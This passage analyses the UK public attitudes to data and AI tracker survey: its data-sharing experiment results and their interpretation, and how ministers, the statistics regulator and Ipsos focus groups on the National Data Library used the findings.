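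The unit is still probably right that safeguards reassure people. Respondents differed only in whether they saw safeguards, so the extra wording probably caused the changes. The largest gain, eight points, was for stolen data, the risk that people had avoided most, and a promise of security is unlikely to have made them more worried about theft. The other waves support the conclusion more directly. In Wave 1, one pair set strict rules against no rules, and people preferred strict rules. In Wave 2, 61% said they would be more comfortable sharing data for fairness checks if a trusted organisation stored it securely and shared it only with privacy protections in place. But to show that safeguards reassure people about AI, Wave 3 would have needed pairs in which only one scenario had a safeguard.

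### Which organisations should share data

The Wave 4 experiment, which followed a recommendation from the statistics regulator, presented scenarios in which one organisation collects data and shares it to help another. In one possible scenario, schools collect data to help the police measure the quality of their work, and people have access only until their project ends. Half the sample read that all the data was anonymised, and the other half that it was all identifiable. The table shows how the organisations scored in each role.

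| Organisation | Sharing, anonymised | Sharing, identifiable | Receiving, anonymised | Receiving, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS services | 70.4 | 69.1 | 75.5 | 75.6 |
| Local authorities | 57.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 60.5 |
| Schools | 48.9 | 42.9 | 52.3 | 48.7 |
| Private healthcare providers | 46.1 | 49.5 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
| The police | 46.0 | 47.6 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| Job centres | 40.9 | 43.9 | 43.3 | 39.6 |
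| Big technology companies | 39.4 | 37.4 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

The organisation receiving the data accounted for 39% of the influence on people's choices, whether the data was anonymised or identifiable. The organisation sharing it accounted for 34% when the data was anonymised and 33% when it was identifiable. Safeguards accounted for 15% and the purpose for 12%. People were particularly wary of big technology companies receiving data. Private healthcare providers also scored lower when receiving data than when sharing it, which the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit linked to widespread worry about companies selling data for profit.

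### Whether anonymity matters

Because the two halves gave such similar results, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit inferred that comfort with data sharing depends less on anonymity than on who collects or uses the data. Identifiability mattered most in Wave 2, but that experiment measured something different.

In Wave 2, one option could include personal details while the other removed them, so a dislike of being identifiable could decide the choice. In Wave 4, both options were always anonymised or both were always identifiable. Suppose identifiability lowers the appeal of any scenario by an amount c. The difference between two identifiable scenarios is then

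(U_A − c) − (U_B − c) = U_A − U_B

which is the same as for anonymised data. Whether c is zero or enormous, the scores don't change, so the experiment couldn't measure a general dislike of identifiable data.

The comparison could detect whether people disliked the use of identifiable data more for some organisations than for others, and it did so for schools. Their score for sharing data fell from 48.9 when the data was anonymised to 42.9 when it was identifiable. The unit's explanation, that people are sensitive about children's data, is convincing. Schools and job centres also scored nearly four points lower as recipients of identifiable data. The seven scores for sharing organisations add up to 349.0 whether the data is anonymised or identifiable, so if schools lose six points, the others must gain six between them. The rise for private healthcare providers, from 46.1 to 49.5, therefore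 doesn't necessarily mean that people felt any better about them sharing identifiable data.

The unit was right, more narrowly, that people still cared who had their data when it was anonymised. For anonymised data, NHS services scored 75.5 as a recipient and big technology companies scored 29.3. If people had not cared who received it, every organisation would have scored close to 50.

Wave 1 is better evidence for the unit's broader claim because it varied organisation and identifiability in the same pairs. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reported that the 33-point gap between the NHS and social media companies was wider than the gap between any other two features. Anonymity also mattered, but the choice of organisation could matter more.

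### Why the shares depend on the options

The reports call each attribute's share of influence its "importance", and this share depends on which options were listed. It is usually calculated as the difference in appeal between the attribute's best and worst options, divided by the sum of those differences for all the attributes. Listing both a very popular and a very unpopular organisation therefore makes the choice of organisation look more important and the other attributes less important.

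A rough calculation with the Wave 4 scores for anonymised data shows how much the apparent importance of each factor depends on the options listed. The best and worst options are 31.0 points apart for the sharing organisation, 46.2 for the receiving organisation, 4.7 for the purpose and 5.6 for the safeguard, so purpose and safeguard together make up 12% of the sum of these gaps. If NHS services and big technology companies are left out, the gaps for the sharing and receiving organisations fall to 16.4 and 15.2 points, and the combined share of purpose and safeguard doubles to 25%, even though people's preferences are the same.

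The official shares for purpose and safeguards are higher than this, at 27% combined. Analysts normally calculate importance for each person and then average the results. If half the respondents strongly prefer one safeguard and half strongly prefer another, both safeguards score about 50, even though the choice between them matters to everyone. This may also be why risks kept a share of about 24% in Wave 3 even though safeguards brought the risks' average scores closer together.

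The purposes in Wave 4 were vague because they had to make sense for any pair of organisations. The four options were to track progress towards a major objective, measure the quality of work, improve the experiences of people who deal with the organisation, and learn more about people living in the UK. Their scores ranged only from 47.5 to 52.4. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit acknowledged that more specific purposes might have produced a different response.

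People can also infer much of the purpose from the recipient's name. Helping the NHS to improve people's experiences suggests better treatment, whereas helping a technology company to do so may suggest a more engaging app. CDEI warned in Wave 1 that people might interpret "new products" differently depending on who was making them. Some of the effect attributed to organisations in Wave 4 was probably due to the purposes people imagined for them.

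More specific purposes produced stronger reactions in other waves. Targeted advertising was clearly unpopular in Wave 1. In Wave 3, where the scenarios named no organisation and the uses ranged from cancer scans to loan decisions, the AI's purpose mattered most. Similarly, identifiability could come first in Wave 2 partly because it was compared with transparency and review, while the organisations stayed the same within each pair.

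The 15% for safeguards in Wave 4 measures how much people cared which safeguard they got, not how much they wanted one at all, because every scenario included one of five safeguards. Letting the public decide on certain uses scored 51.4 with both anonymised and identifiable data. Full transparency about who has access scored 53.1 with anonymised data but 49.7 with identifiable data. Trusted research environments, which let people work with data online but not download it, scored 48.5 and 50.0 respectively. These differences are small, and people may not have known what a trusted research environment was before they read the one-sentence description. An option with no safeguard, like the "no rules" option in Wave 1, would probably have scored much lower and raised the share for safeguards.

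## How the survey was used in policy and public dialogue

In the foreword to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's report on Wave 3 of the tracker, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, wrote that its findings would "continue to underpin the government's approach to AI and data".

A claim that the survey influenced policy can mean several things. For a bill on data sharing, a minister may promise that the survey will inform it, or an official document may cite a figure from the survey. Civil servants may design a project around the findings, such as a trial of the safeguards people prefer. The government may also change a decision because of the survey, for example by dropping a clause it would otherwise have kept. A changed decision is the strongest kind of influence and the hardest to prove, because nobody can observe what the government would have done without the survey.

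Most documented uses of the tracker are promises or citations. In two cases, it is linked to the design of a later research project. None of the ministers and officials quoted below named a decision that the survey changed.

### What ministers and officials promised

In the Wave 1 report, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) described a network it led for organisations across Whitehall that work on data policy and social research. The network gave CDEI a way to share results with other departments, but its existence doesn't show that anyone there acted on them. CDEI also grouped Wave 1's online respondents by their attitudes to data, to "help tailor insights and policy".

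When CDEI announced the Wave 1 results, it pointed to two projects that would help with the public's concerns. One was a prize challenge, run with the United States, for technologies for analysing sensitive data while protecting privacy. The other was a standard for public bodies to explain how they use algorithms in decisions. Both matched respondents' concerns, but they were already under way, so the survey can't have prompted them.

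In the Wave 2 report, Edwina Dunn, chair of the advisory board of the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (then still CDEI), wrote that the findings would inform work to help organisations get demographic data and test their systems for bias. For example, an employer needs to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether a recruitment system rejects Black applicants more often than White ones, but it may not have collected that information. Among online respondents, 69% were comfortable sharing their ethnicity for such checks, 68% their gender and 61% the region they live in. Among telephone respondents, 47% were comfortable sharing their ethnicity, 55% their gender and 55% their region.

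The online figures are probably too high because Savanta needed people's ethnicity, gender and region to fill its quotas, so anyone who dislikes giving out those details was less likely to be in the sample. Even if the 69% figure is right, a fairness test could miss about three in ten people, and its results would be misleading if the system treated them differently from the rest. More encouragingly, Black respondents in Wave 1 were more comfortable than any other ethnic group with sharing personal data to check that services are fair (72%). Dunn's foreword explained where CDEI planned to use the Wave 2 finding.

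In the foreword to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's Wave 4 report, the AI minister Feryal Clark said the survey's findings would help to align the National Data Library, a plan to make public-sector data easier to find and use, with public values. She also mentioned two other projects but did not tie them directly to the survey. One was the "newly proposed Data Bill", which became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The government had proposed the bill before it published the survey results, so the results can at most have affected later changes to it. The other was the government's approach to digital identity, which Clark said rested on "extensive public dialogue" and work with industry.

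Digital identity became a public controversy after the government announced a national digital ID scheme in September 2025. In January 2026, Ipsos (2026) found that opposition to ID cards had doubled since July 2025, and linked the rise to worries about privacy and a lack of trust in the government to run the scheme. The Tony Blair Institute's *What Does the UK Public Think About Digital ID?* (2026) disputes the idea that almost everyone now opposes the scheme, but opposition could have doubled without becoming that widespread. The tracker's last interviews took place thirteen months before the announcement, and its general questions about trust could hardly have predicted how people would react to a particular scheme.

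The National Data Library went ahead, and DSIT's *National Data Library* (2026), a progress update from January, put its backing at over £100 million. On the same day, the UK government (2026) listed five new projects to connect data across public services, including one to target help with energy bills. Finding people who need such help had been the second most popular of six uses of AI in Wave 3 of the survey. The survey may not have influenced the choice of project, since governments have many other reasons to help with energy bills.

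### Who cited it

Researchers outside government cited the tracker about two months after the Wave 1 results appeared. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Who cares what the public think?* (2022), a review of evidence on public attitudes to regulating technology, quoted the finding that only 26% of people knew at least a fair amount about digital regulation. It also reported that 31% agreed that the digital sector is regulated enough to protect their interests, while 30% disagreed. It concluded that few people were confident that protections exist. But the other 39% took neither side, and many of them may not have known what the rules were.

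Understanding Patient Data's *Evidence from literature review* (2026) also lists the tracker in its references, although the entry for Wave 1 links to the Wave 4 page.

DSIT's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 29 March 2023, relied on existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it states that CDEI's research into AI governance informed policy development.

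That research was separate from the tracker. On the day of the white paper, CDEI (2023) published the results of focus groups and a poll of 4,120 adults in Britain about transparency, fairness and accountability in AI. The study is easy to confuse with the tracker because CDEI conducted it in 2022, the year of Wave 2, with a sample of similar size. Any influence it had on the white paper can't be credited to the tracker.

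### The statistics regulator's recommendation

The clearest documented link between the tracker and a later project began with a July 2023 review by the Office for Statistics Regulation of how government shares and links data for research and statistics. The regulator's *The current data sharing and linkage landscape across government* reports that many interviewees said some senior leaders were nervous about sharing data because they feared public resistance. The interviewees connected this nervousness with a poor understanding of what the public thinks.

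The first of the review's sixteen recommendations was that the government should know the public's views on data sharing and linkage. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Executive Summary* called the tracker a source of "valuable insight" and said such surveys should be "maintained and enhanced", for example to cover linkage. The UK Statistics Authority, the regulator's parent body, also told a parliamentary inquiry about the review.

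Wave 3 fieldwork began a month later, without questions on linkage. In July 2024, the Office for Statistics Regulation's follow-up report, *Data Sharing and Linkage for the Public Good* (2024), judged that there had been "some progress" and reported that the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) was developing a question on sharing and linkage for Wave 4. In the Wave 4 report that December, the RTA quoted the recommendation and presented its data-sharing experiment as a response. These documents show an outside body changing the survey's design, whereas ministers had promised that the survey would change policy.

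The RTA might have studied data sharing anyway, since Wave 2 had already included an experiment on it. It also met only part of the request. Sharing means moving data from one organisation to another, while linkage means matching records about the same person across datasets and combining them. A hospital shares data when it sends a council a list of patients who need home visits. If the council then matches the list to its housing records to see which patients live in damp homes, it is linking data, and this reveals something that neither organisation knew before. In Wave 4's scenarios, one organisation shared data with another, but nothing told respondents that anyone would combine the records, which someone might object to even if they accepted the sharing.

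A separate Wave 4 question asked whether government departments share data about specific individuals with each other. Among online respondents, 27% believed that departments always do and 46% that they sometimes do. This is useful to know before announcing a data-sharing scheme, but the question did not measure whether people approve of the sharing.

In its follow-up, the Office for Statistics Regulation also cited the tracker's Wave 3 findings that many people feel they lack control over their data and doubt that all groups benefit equally. It noted that these findings matched what its partners were already telling it about involving the public, so it would probably have reached the same view without them. In its revised recommendation, the regulator asked for specific questions on linkage and for organisations to publicise successful data-sharing projects.

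No fifth wave of the survey has appeared, so the request to maintain it remains unmet. The newer Public Engagement Survey covers some related topics. In it, DSIT found that 72% of adults were comfortable with the government using data to uncover patterns and trends, compared with 54% for businesses. Its headline results do not cover linking records.

### Focus groups on the National Data Library

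DSIT also used the tracker to choose people for a study of the National Data Library. Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2025) describes ten online focus groups and ten telephone interviews with digitally excluded people, with 79 participants in all, held between 11 February and 5 March 2025. There were four focus groups in England and two each in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, with separate groups for the ABC1 and C2DE social grades. Each group met once for two hours, which is short for a public dialogue, but participants learned about the plan and discussed it before giving their final views.

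To get a range of opinions, Ipsos recruited the groups partly by attitudinal segments from the tracker, of the kind CDEI had created in Wave 1 with policy in mind. The 69 participants included 19 "distrusting data sceptics" and 14 "enthusiastic tech pros". The survey therefore influenced who took part, but it is much less clear that it influenced the questions. Ipsos used its own surveys for the background polling figures, and the discussion guide quotes the statistics regulator on the government's failure to share data. One question, on how much departments share data now, resembles the one in Wave 4, but any study of this subject would probably ask it.

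Moderators first asked what the name "National Data Library" brought to mind. Many people pictured one central store of personal data that anybody could enter, and one called it "a hacker's dream". The moderators then explained that the library could work more like a catalogue. Departments would keep their own data, and the library would help authorised people find it and agree terms of access. Most participants felt more comfortable after hearing this, although some kept returning to the idea of a central store.

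The groups also discussed hypothetical uses of the library. In one, officials linked individuals' anonymised health and social security records. In another, technology companies received education data to build AI tools for marking schoolwork. Participants worried that such tools would replace teachers, lose the "human touch" and favour wealthier schools. Marking homework had been one of the least popular uses of AI in Wave 3, and these concerns suggest that people's objections went beyond fairness in grading.

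Most focus group participants had assumed that departments already share a great deal of data, and were surprised to hear how little they share. Some refused to believe it. The digitally excluded were often less surprised, because they had dealt with public services that failed to pass on information. Ipsos reports that one focus group participant from Wales described struggling to get doctors' records transferred after university. Such experiences help explain why someone can distrust the government with data and still want it to share more.

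### What discussion can explain and surveys can count

The focus groups help explain why the purpose of data sharing seemed to matter so little in the Wave 4 experiment. Ipsos found that purpose was "the key driver of acceptability", and that people judged whether a purpose was legitimate by the type of organisation asking for the data. They expected public bodies to work for the public good and private companies to seek profit. Respondents in Wave 4 may have inferred purposes from the names of organisations in the same way. A survey can show that people prefer the NHS to technology companies, but researchers would need to ask a follow-up question to learn what people think each would do with the data.

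Discussion also lets people raise options that the researchers left out. Wave 4's experiment didn't allow anyone to refuse to share data. People in the focus groups often suggested a right to opt out, and they also wanted to check their own records for mistakes.

A survey is needed to find out how common such views are. Participants in the Welsh groups seemed more comfortable with government data sharing than those elsewhere, but there were only two Welsh groups, and a few talkative people could have created that impression. Wave 4's boosted Welsh sample was large enough to test whether the difference was real. The number of sceptics in the groups also can't be used to estimate their share of the population, because Ipsos chose the mix of participants.

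Explanation also changes opinions. This makes dialogue useful for learning what people would accept once they understood a plan, but less useful for predicting their reaction to an announcement, because most of the public will never spend two hours with a moderator. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation recommended deliberative focus groups and behavioural experiments alongside the survey as early as the Wave 1 report. *Feelings about sharing data can be context and time dependent* (Tarran, 2023) reported that Helen Miller-Bakewell of the statistics regulator similarly thought one survey or focus group was not enough.

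### Measuring opinion and giving people a say

Critics doubt that asking people more often gives them more influence. Connected by Data objected that the 2023 white paper recognised the importance of public voice but did not explain how the government would put this into practice, or how regulators and AI companies would have to act on what people said. Two years before the tracker ended, a review by the Ada Lovelace Institute treated public attitudes as evidence for the debate on regulation. Its later survey with the Alan Turing Institute found that 72% of the public would be more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62% in 2023, according to UKTN's *British public demands AI laws despite government’s hands off approach, survey finds* (2025). After a further survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the government's shift away from regulation did not match public attitudes,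 as CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported.

Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* quotes Keir Starmer, as prime minister, promising to "test and understand AI before we regulate it". The government's position is defensible, because people who would feel more comfortable with a law haven't necessarily considered what it should contain or what it would cost, and elected governments may disagree with polls. But it fits less well with the claim that public attitudes "underpin" policy, unless ministers explain why they departed from those attitudes.

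A government could follow every poll and still give people little say, because officials would choose the questions and interpret the answers. In response to this complaint, the government can point to its dialogues, such as the National Data Library groups, where moderators told participants that the details were still open and that the government was keen to hear their views.

Ipsos reported that participants found the library's name misleading. It warned that the name might anchor their views, so correcting the misunderstanding would take sustained effort. Ministers had announced the name before the groups met, and DSIT was still using it in January 2026. The public could not read Ipsos's findings until 15 April 2026, more than a year after the last session.
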